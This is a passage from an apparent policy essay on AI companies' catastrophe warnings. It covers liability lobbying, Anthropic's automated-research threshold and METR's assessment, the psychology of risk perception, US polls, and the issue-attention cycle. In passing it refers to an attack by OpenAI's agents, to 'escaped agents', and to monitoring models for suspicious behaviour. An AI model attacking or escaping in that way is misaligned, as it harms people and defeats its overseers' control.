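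The two companies split again over Illinois's SB 3444. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. Tolomia (2026) explains in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that the developer would also have to publish safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion. OpenAI backed the bill. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed it and that its spokesman Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

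OpenAI's support for the bill is the best evidence that developers warn of catastrophe to share the blame in advance. Its chief executive had signed the extinction statement, and the company was asking for protection from lawsuits over mass deaths. Anthropic gave up the same protection by opposing the bill, so this explanation fits Anthropic poorly. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals may still gain from strict liability, because the rivals would pay damages more often.

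There is little sign that developers want rules in order to crush small competitors. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to adopt a transparency framework and employ outside auditors. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that legislators modelled it on laws in New York and California, and that industry lobbyists had urged them towards a "de facto" national standard. This self-interested lobbying looks like a preference for one predictable set of rules over fifty different ones, and start-ups don't bear the compliance costs.

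Amodei's proposals go further. In a June essay he called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models above a computing threshold and for government power to block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). That power would hurt the leading companies most. However, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold, so the burden on the company would depend on where legislators set theirs.

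The argument that companies use regulation against their competitors is stronger for the large companies. Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry would probably have to fund, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected that "a handful of entities" must not control the effort. A shared limit on the pace of development would also help companies that are behind. Musk, whose company trails the leaders, supports a slowdown and wants competitors to test each other's models before release.

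### Promises kept and weakened

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell short lasted until February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise. By late 2026 it was worth more than 400 times as much, so keeping the promise had become far more expensive. Its current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow "unilaterally".

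A sincere leader who feared less careful rivals would do this, and so would one who cared only about revenue. But this conduct rules out the idea that fear of catastrophe outweighs everything else at these companies. Similarly, OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a much more capable model on 28 August, a few weeks after its chief scientist signed the July statement.

Some warnings did lead to costly or awkward steps, including OpenAI's training pause and both companies' commitments to let evaluators work inside them. Reputation explains the timing fairly well. The employees' statement came in July, Coxon's posts spread in early September, and Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. But he also cited the summer's faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents, and either could have led someone who was simply worried to write the essay. Zuckerberg was under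 similar pressure from senior staff and took the opposite position.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company can meet it in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of improvement in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Its account of the second test changed quickly in the second half of 2026, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describe:

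| 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August, public risk report | AI is speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | The central estimate is just below 2, and the true figure could plausibly be higher |
| 26 October, prospectus | The company might notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November, first amendment | This has already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
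| 9 November, report on its Mythos 5.2 model | That model has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November, second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two positions are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not.

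METR's other report covered the situation in October, after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and thought that AI's help with research accounted for most of the change. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the report's caveats, including that the speed-up may not extend to messy tasks that can't be graded automatically.

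In August, Anthropic gave the public a more reassuring account than its private one, whereas an advertiser would have rounded 1.97 up to 2. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a weak survey of how staff used the models. Errors in the reassuring direction are closer to the old pattern of producer denial than to hype, though a shortfall of 0.03 may just reflect caution about an uncertain number.

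The November announcement looks more like legal disclosure than publicity. It came nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and news of accelerating research could attract investors, but Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A company that omits an important fact from a prospectus risks lawsuits from shareholders, which is reason enough to include it. Disclosure offers less protection against lawsuits from victims, because evidence that a company knew of a danger can help them show that it was reckless.

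Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and test its systems more thoroughly. It continued to develop new models while it studied the implications. This decision is consistent with a sincere belief in the danger, combined with the view that stopping alone would achieve nothing. But the company also had a financial reason to continue, so the episode can't show whether belief or profit decided the matter.

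The companies' conduct suggests that their fear of catastrophe is real, particularly at Anthropic, and that competition and money determine what they do about it.

### How people treat a warning from an interested party

People find a speaker more convincing when the message goes against the speaker's interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students arguments about the power of the courts, attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded few students when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. In a 1978 study by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken, a speech against a polluting company was more persuasive when the audience expected the speaker to side with business.

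By that logic, a warning from the head of an AI company should be unusually persuasive. But this works only if listeners believe that the speaker has something to lose, and many suspect that the speaker secretly stands to gain. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, and China called the slowdown proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

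Listeners also correct poorly for a speaker's bias, even when they know about it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high. When the guessers were told this, they discounted the advice, but not by enough, and the advisers inflated their figures further.

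The guessers at least knew the direction of the bias. With AI, people can suppose that companies exaggerate the danger to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation, and can choose whichever theory suits their existing opinion. None of these experiments tested warnings about AI. A direct test would give people the same warning from a chief executive, an employee who had resigned and an independent scientist, and then ask what they wanted the government to do. Until then, independent checks matter more than the tone of a warning. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, and its finding that Anthropic had understated the acceleration is hard to dismiss as either hype or denial.

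### Ignorance and neglect

Warnings from AI developers reduce ignorance. Officials can no longer credibly dismiss AI catastrophe as a fantasy of people who don't understand the technology, and employees have told the public things that their companies' reports left out or softened.

The warnings have done less to reduce neglect. Within about five months of the 2023 statement, Britain had held its AI Safety Summit and announced the body that became the AI Security Institute. The statement probably helped, though the success of ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas. The 2026 warnings helped to bring about a voluntary accord and some debate on limits, but public spending remained tiny. A warning may even increase neglect if the person giving it carries on building AI, because people reasonably judge danger by behaviour as well as words.

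Warnings have reduced neglect most when they came with a way for others to check or enforce, such as an audit law or evaluators inside a company. Without that, the producer still decides. When Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met, no US law required it to slow down.

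## Whether people believe in a disaster with no precedent

Warnings from AI developers can reduce neglect only if people believe them. In a mid-September 2026 Politico poll, about half of the Americans polled thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

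The absurdity heuristic and normalcy bias should lead most people to dismiss the danger from AI. But research on fear suggests that AI should frighten the public more than it frightens experts, because it is new, hard to control and possibly deadly.

### Why people might dismiss the danger

The absurdity heuristic usually serves people well, for example when they dismiss someone selling a perpetual motion machine. It fails when the evidence for a strange claim is good, as with the man in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* who rejects evolution because he is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, thinks the heuristic does especially badly with forecasts of technology, because daily life changes so much in fifty years that an accurate description of the future would sound ridiculous. In 1913, US prosecutors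 charged the radio inventor Lee de Forest with fraud, partly over his company's promise to soon send speech across the Atlantic. A jury acquitted him, and AT&T's engineers sent speech across the Atlantic in 1915.

Stories of ridiculed forecasts that came true are a biased sample, since people forget the many that deserved ridicule. A claim that sounds absurd is somewhat less likely to be true, but it is a mistake to reject it for that reason alone.

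Other people's calm can contribute to normalcy bias. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke came under the door of a room. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When two others in the room were secretly working for the experimenters and ignored the smoke, only 10 percent did, even as the air turned hazy. People look around to see whether others are worried, while trying not to look worried themselves. Someone who reads that AI could kill everyone and then sees the neighbours going to work is in a similar position, though the experiment concerned bystanders in an emergency.

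The availability heuristic can also mislead people who remember only small disasters. Researchers who studied flood plains in the 1960s found that residents treated the worst recent flood as roughly the worst possible one. Later work found that dams and levees made floods rarer but led people to take fewer precautions, so average yearly damage rose. If people judge AI the same way, a series of accidents that did little damage could convince them that AI accidents are minor.

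Insensitivity to scale, including Wiener's mass numbing, can occur even when people believe in the disaster. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. One explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and choose an amount based on how that image makes them feel, regardless of the number of birds.

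Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested something similar for human extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead was worse than the step from 80 percent dead to extinction. Fewer thought so when prompted to think about the long-term future. The majority's answer is still sensible for someone who cares only about people now alive, because the first step kills four times as many of them as the second.

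### Why they might be alarmed

Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards and found that two qualities explained most of the pattern in the ratings. One was dread, which people feel towards hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which describes hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. In Slovic's 1987 summary of this work, League of Women Voters members and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose rankings followed annual deaths much more closely, ranked it 20th.

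AI scores highly on both qualities. Its own makers call it potentially uncontrollable, and most people have no idea how it works.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein added that strong emotion makes people ignore the odds, which he called probability neglect. He relied partly on a 2001 experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid different risks. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was a painful electric shock, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

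| Habit of mind | What it predicts about AI |
|---|---|
| Absurdity heuristic | Most people reject the idea of extinction without considering the evidence |
| Normalcy bias | People hear the warnings but go on planning and behaving as before |
| Availability | People fear the dangers they have seen, and treat past accidents as the worst that can happen |
| Insensitivity to scale | People who accept the danger want little more done about it than about much smaller ones |
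| Dread | The public worries more than experts do and wants strict rules |
| Probability neglect | Frightened people want the same measures whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent |

With this many mechanisms, a psychologist could explain almost any poll result afterwards. Polls are more useful for testing the absurdity heuristic and dread, because the two predict opposite answers from most people.

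### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Most Americans appear to fear an AI disaster. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38 percent very and 35 percent somewhat), while 11 percent were not concerned at all. Politico's poll got a similar result with different answer options. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

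Americans also want the strict rules that Slovic's work would predict. Quinnipiac found that 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Since only 73 percent were concerned about survival, at least 13 percent of adults supported the standards without that concern. Misuse, lost jobs and distrust of the companies probably account for much of the demand for regulation.

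Probability neglect predicts public opinion less well. If people ignored the odds and thought only of extinction, they should want AI stopped. CBS News found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Support for a halt was higher in Politico's poll, where 48 percent favored a pause and 31 percent favored continued development, but the wording of the question suggested that AI might already be "good enough".

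Research on extinction in general also suggests that people pay attention to the odds. In *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans how likely human extinction was this century, and the median answer was 5 percent. People thought the chance would have to be around 30 percent before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Such a high threshold is far from panic and may even be a form of neglect, given that in Jones's model a 1 percent risk from AI alone can justify spending a large share of GDP. But an issue can deserve a great deal of money without being the top priority, and participants did want society to spend much more on prevention.

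Availability may explain what people fear most about AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Everyone can recall people misusing a technology, but few people had heard of an AI agent attacking anything before the summer of 2026. One-third is a large share for such a new danger, and the news about OpenAI's agents may have contributed to it. An AI catastrophe could happen either way, so the split doesn't make the 73 percent less impressive. But it suggests voters would more readily support controls on misuse than research on keeping AI systems under control.

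None of these mechanisms explains why Democrats worry more than Republicans. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI in general very serious. President Trump had spent the month dismissing the warnings, and people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. Even so, most of his voters disagreed with him about the risk to humanity.

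### How much a survey answer shows

People can tell a pollster that AI might end the world without having to act on it. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly chosen respondents to see how much the wording affected the results. It mattered a good deal: when Pew offered a middle answer between "more excited" and "more concerned", 37 percent chose it, and only 9 percent were more excited. But in every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive.

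The comparison is reassuring about the public's general mood but less so about extinction, because only the Quinnipiac question that Roser adds at the end concerns human survival. He takes its 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the question asked how concerned people were that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat concerned", as could someone who puts it at one in three.

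Some people may also have used the question to express their dislike of AI. Someone angry about losing work to a chatbot is unlikely to defend the industry when a pollster asks about human survival. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

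These opinions do not seem very developed. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds, and that on some questions about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" when Pew offers it. People also seem to find it easier to say that they are worried than to say what worries them. In Quinnipiac's polling, only about 2 percent gave no answer on human survival, but 12 percent had no opinion on whether people or autonomous agents were the bigger danger.

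Politico's poll warrants more caution than Quinnipiac's, because the firm Public First conducted it online. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, since their results can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. If Public First let anyone sign up, some of the 17 percent who said AI was "almost certain" to be able to destroy humanity may have answered carelessly.

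More specific survey questions would help show whether people believe in the risk. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely extinction was within 10 years and within 50, and which threat to humanity was the most likely. Questions that include a date or a comparison are harder to answer without thinking, though the answers still don't prove belief.

What people do with their money is better evidence of what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that anyone who expected extinction or enormous wealth soon would have less reason to save, so if many people expected either, long-term interest rates should rise. They found no sign of such an expectation at the time. Their argument concerns investors, who may differ from the public, and AI has changed a lot since 2023. But it suggests a check on the 17 percent, since people who were nearly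 certain that AI would destroy humanity in their lifetimes would have little reason to pay into a pension.

The polls are therefore strong evidence against the absurdity heuristic, at least in the United States. Someone who finds an idea ridiculous has no reason to call it very concerning, and a few careless or angry answers can't turn 11 percent into 73 percent. The polls are weaker evidence against normalcy bias, because people can worry sincerely about AI and still use it, save for retirement and rank it low among the country's problems, and a poll that asks only about worry won't detect this.

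### Films, news and daily use

AI catastrophe has no precedent, but many films have depicted one. Yudkowsky noticed in 2008 that journalists kept mentioning *The Terminator* in articles about AI. They knew it was fiction, but they treated it as something that had happened once and might happen again. Films can therefore take the place of memories of a real disaster. Wiener thought instead that Hollywood makes such disasters look silly.

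The nearest evidence comes from climate change. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which global warming abruptly freezes the northern hemisphere. People who had seen it were more worried about climate change than people who had not, although those who chose to see it may already have been more worried. This counts slightly against Wiener's guess. Films probably have only a modest effect on fear of AI, since Quinnipiac found that people fear human misuse more than autonomous machines, and the reverse would be expected if they took their ideas from *The Terminator*.

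Vivid stories can also distort what people will pay to prevent. Eric Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average they offered $17.19 to cover the flight home and $7.44 to cover the entire trip, including that flight. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the US government was guarding against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. The equivalent for AI would be to prepare for a robot uprising while neglecting hospitals, backup systems and other defences that would help in almost any crisis.

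Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for a 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Some critics of extinction warnings had feared that the warnings would distract people from these harms. Participants worried more about present harms throughout, which suggests that a headline can raise concern about catastrophe without making it people's main concern.

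Using AI every day might make it seem harmless. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who learned that the benefits were large judged the risks to be smaller, although they had learned nothing about the risks. People seem to judge both benefits and risks by their overall feeling about a technology. Yudkowsky admits he did this himself. He expected more good from AI than from any other technology and at first felt no anxiety about it.

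Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a survey by Gallup and Microsoft in 37 countries that partly supports this. Frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried about it less. Gallup's researchers can't tell whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or whether people who are already comfortable use it more. They also measured only whether people trust AI to give accurate information, and someone can rely on a chatbot for recipes while still fearing what later systems might do.

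Using AI seems to reassure Americans very little. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found in August 2026 that half of Americans were worried about AI, as were 48 percent of those who used it daily. In Gallup's survey, negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were also among the most worried countries, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

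A purely psychological account has trouble explaining this difference. If dread and the absurdity heuristic are features of the human mind, they should work in much the same way in Toronto and Jakarta. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps trust in government, hopes for economic growth or how much people hear about the warnings. Gallup asked about feelings towards AI in general, not about extinction, so belief in an AI threat to humanity may follow a different pattern. The review *What does the public think about AI?* also cautions against generalising from its finding that British and American people may lean towards concern.

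### Experts and officials

Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about ultra-rare catastrophes, but it isn't clear that they do with AI. In a 2025 Pew report, 51 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. Slovic found the same pattern for nuclear power. The two groups are much closer on extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, about the same as the 5 percent that ordinary Americans gave Coleman and Caviola.

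Expertise doesn't remove the biases either. Yudkowsky tells how the physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard suggested that a chain reaction could power a nuclear weapon. He also cites seven leading geotechnical engineers who predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. Yudkowsky himself once gave a 90 percent chance that someone would develop artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and by 2008 he called that statement gibberish.

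The 2022 tournament is a more recent example of experts expecting too little change. Superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3 percent that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Normalcy bias would produce this kind of error, though one question isn't enough to show that forecasters are always too conservative about AI. The superforecasters, who were further off on the Olympiad, also gave a lower chance of extinction from AI by 2100, at 0.38 percent compared with the specialists' 3 percent.

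Yudkowsky warns against concluding that anyone who doubts the danger is biased. Every uncomfortable idea resembles some known error, so people who know the list of biases can always find one in their opponents. He thinks they should first show that their opponents have the facts wrong. A sceptic could just as easily accuse worried researchers of probability neglect or of being swayed by films. Knowing the biases helps more with predicting what people will believe than with working out whether AI is dangerous.

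Politicians appear to be at least as prone to common decision-making errors as their voters. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave the same decision problems to members of parliament and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and published the results in 2018 as *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to stick with a policy when the researchers described it as the existing one, and more likely to keep putting money into a failing project. The existing policy on AI in most countries is to let companies proceed, so this bias would favour inaction even among officials who accept that the danger is real.

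Officials also know that people will judge them afterwards. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave volunteers a case in which a city had decided not to hire a watchman for a drawbridge that might cause a flood. Among volunteers who knew only what the city had known, 24 percent thought it should have taken precautions, while 57 percent of those who also learned that a flood had happened found the city negligent. Telling people to ignore hindsight made almost no difference.

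The same hindsight makes prevention look easier than it was. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had seen warning signs in the rubber seals that failed. Yudkowsky points out that to prevent the accident, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time. A minister who receives warnings about AI, pandemics, cyberattacks and floods in the same week faces the same difficulty. Fear of later blame should push ministers to take precautions against moderate AI accidents, but, like companies, they are underdeterred when it comes to the largest catastrophes.

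## Whether attention to AI risk rises and fades in a cycle

The polls of September 2026 recorded Americans' worries in a month when AI danger was leading the evening news. Such worry can change policy only if it lasts. The American economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem usually rises sharply and then fades while the problem remains. If AI follows this pattern, the alarm of 2026 should subside even if AI is no safer. Attention that stays high for years without a disaster would be evidence against his theory.

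### Downs's cycle

Downs wrote about American concern for the environment, which had grown much faster than the environment itself had changed. *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of his essay, includes his five stages:

1. The problem is already bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event, or something else, alarms the public. People also feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly, partly because Americans press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution.
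3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that millions benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Drivers cause traffic jams and smog, for example, but they like having cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about a threatening subject and others get bored. By then, another issue is usually alarming the public.
5. The issue enters a long limbo, with occasional revivals. It still gets more attention than it did before the cycle, and the agencies and programmes that the alarm produced usually survive.

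Downs thought conditions were usually far worse in the first stage of the cycle than by the time the public took an interest. With AI, the danger is probably increasing instead, because the models keep getting more capable. If public interest in AI risk faded, it would do so while the danger was growing.

Downs argued that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these share three traits. A minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. The social arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. The problem is not exciting, or no longer is.

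AI catastrophe fits the first trait in an odd way, because everyone would be a victim but nobody has suffered from one yet. Downs argued that daily suffering keeps people's minds on a problem. The second trait fits well, since AI companies, their shareholders and their customers benefit from the development that creates the danger.

Downs's third trait, that the problem is not exciting in itself, fits AI risk badly, because escaped agents, protest resignations and feuding executives make good stories. But Downs noted that interest in the causes of the 1960s race riots dropped sharply once the riots were no longer on television every night, so public excitement lasts only if there are new events.

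People worried about AI can also blame a handful of well-known companies, whose leaders most Americans distrust. Many fading issues lack such a target. In a student guide to Downs, Simonpoli (2023) suggests that Americans find it hard to stay angry about racism because there is no small group to blame, whereas people who worry about climate change can blame the fossil fuel industry. People can demand action against AI companies without giving up much themselves, at least until a slowdown affects products they use.

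### How the theory has held up

Downs relied on his own impression of the environmental debate. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for cycles in US government activity. They counted 2,071 times between 1933 and 1982 that it created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. Two-thirds of the organisational changes in environmental policy, for example, came in the 1970s. The peaks came during or just after the periods when public concern was highest.

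Activity didn't fall back to its old level afterwards. Defence had 13 changes in the 1930s, 250 in the 1940s and at least 29 in every later decade. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's claim that the cycle has lasting effects. The counts are weaker evidence on whether people get bored, because counts by decade can't detect a burst of interest that lasted a year or two.

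After attention to an issue peaked, governments mostly replaced existing organisations instead of creating new ones. The first AI safety bodies have already gone through something similar. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so both bodies survived but lost "safety" from their names.

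Attention to climate change hasn't faded as Downs's theory would suggest. Hulme's *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* identifies an early spike in Western coverage between 1989 and 1991. But Holt and Barkemeyer's *Media coverage of sustainable development issues* (2012) found a clear upward trend across 112 newspapers. Coverage of climate change rose and fell in a series of cycles, while coverage of sustainable development jumped to new levels and stayed there. Attention to a problem can therefore rise and fall in cycles and still grow for decades.

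Genetically modified crops are a less encouraging precedent, and a closer one to AI because they were also a profitable new technology. In 2000, campaigners found that StarLink, a modified corn approved only for animal feed, had got into taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells nationwide, other companies recalled millions of boxes, and the developer dismissed the head of its crop division. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes a record spike in coverage that was still small compared with other science stories of the time. Public concern remained minimal and regulation changed only slightly.

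Nisbet and Huge attribute this partly to bad timing, since the story competed with the disputed 2000 presidential election. They draw on the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who argued in 1988 that newspapers and legislatures can deal with only a limited number of problems at once, so when one gains attention, another usually loses it. Another reason was that editors gave the story to business and science reporters, who wrote about companies and regulators. Political reporters might have treated it as a scandal, because the Environmental Protection Agency had known of the contamination since 1997. The kind of reporters who cover AI risk may therefore matter as much as how often they cover it.

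### Attention to AI since ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 began the rise in attention to AI, and the open letter calling for a pause (March 2023) and the extinction statement (May 2023) added to it. Nobody seems to have published a count of news about AI catastrophe that runs from then until late 2026. Several partial measures exist, and most of them cover AI in general:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
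|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries | | 1,557 | 1,889 | |
| AI laws passed by US states | | 49 | 131 | a record |
| Company annual reports that mention AI risk | 4.8% | 9.8% | 30.4% | 41.2% |

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question every year, so its figures are the best measure of concern. Concern jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release and then stayed almost level for two years. Downs's theory is about attention, and people can remain worried about something they rarely think about. But if boredom had reduced people's concern, a drop should have appeared by 2025.

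The figures for legislative mentions come from the *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and those for state laws come from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*. The record in 2025 is from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also reports that US federal policy shifted towards deregulation. These counts include speeches and laws about investment, schools and deepfakes, so they can rise while interest in catastrophe falls.

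The company figures are from *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), and incomplete data for 2026 suggest that the share of reports mentioning AI risk is still rising. Annual reports lag behind events, since most of those from 2023 cover financial years that ended in 2022. Companies write them for investors, so the risks they mention are probably mostly risks to the business. Even in 2025, 59 percent of the reports did not mention AI risk.

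Catastrophe was a small part of news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024, and used a language model to list the harms each described. Existential risks made up 6.7 percent of the risk coverage in North America and 9.0 percent in Europe. Worldwide, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind harms to society, legal rights, content safety and people's thinking, and ahead of environmental harms. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news sites.

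Attention to AI as a whole therefore didn't fall after 2023, but governments' attention to catastrophe probably did. The international summits moved away from safety, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In Downs's third stage, the public realizes how much it would have to give up to solve a problem. Something similar seems to have happened here, but mostly among politicians.

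Attention to catastrophe clearly rose again in 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, ABC, NBC and CBS all led their evening news with AI risk. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla 2026) reported this as a complaint, on a conservative website that monitors the press for liberal bias. Evening news reaches many people who never read technology reporting, so AI risk had reached a wider public than StarLink did. One night's coverage is a sign of a peak, but it can't show whether that peak was higher than the one in 2023.

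Polls can't settle that either. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. Quinnipiac's figure in September 2026 was higher, at 73 percent, but Quinnipiac asked about concern for human survival, and the different wording could explain the gap. Google's search data are also limited, because Google reports searches for a term relative to that term's own peak, and most people who search for "AI" are probably looking for a tool to use.

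### Panics and cascades

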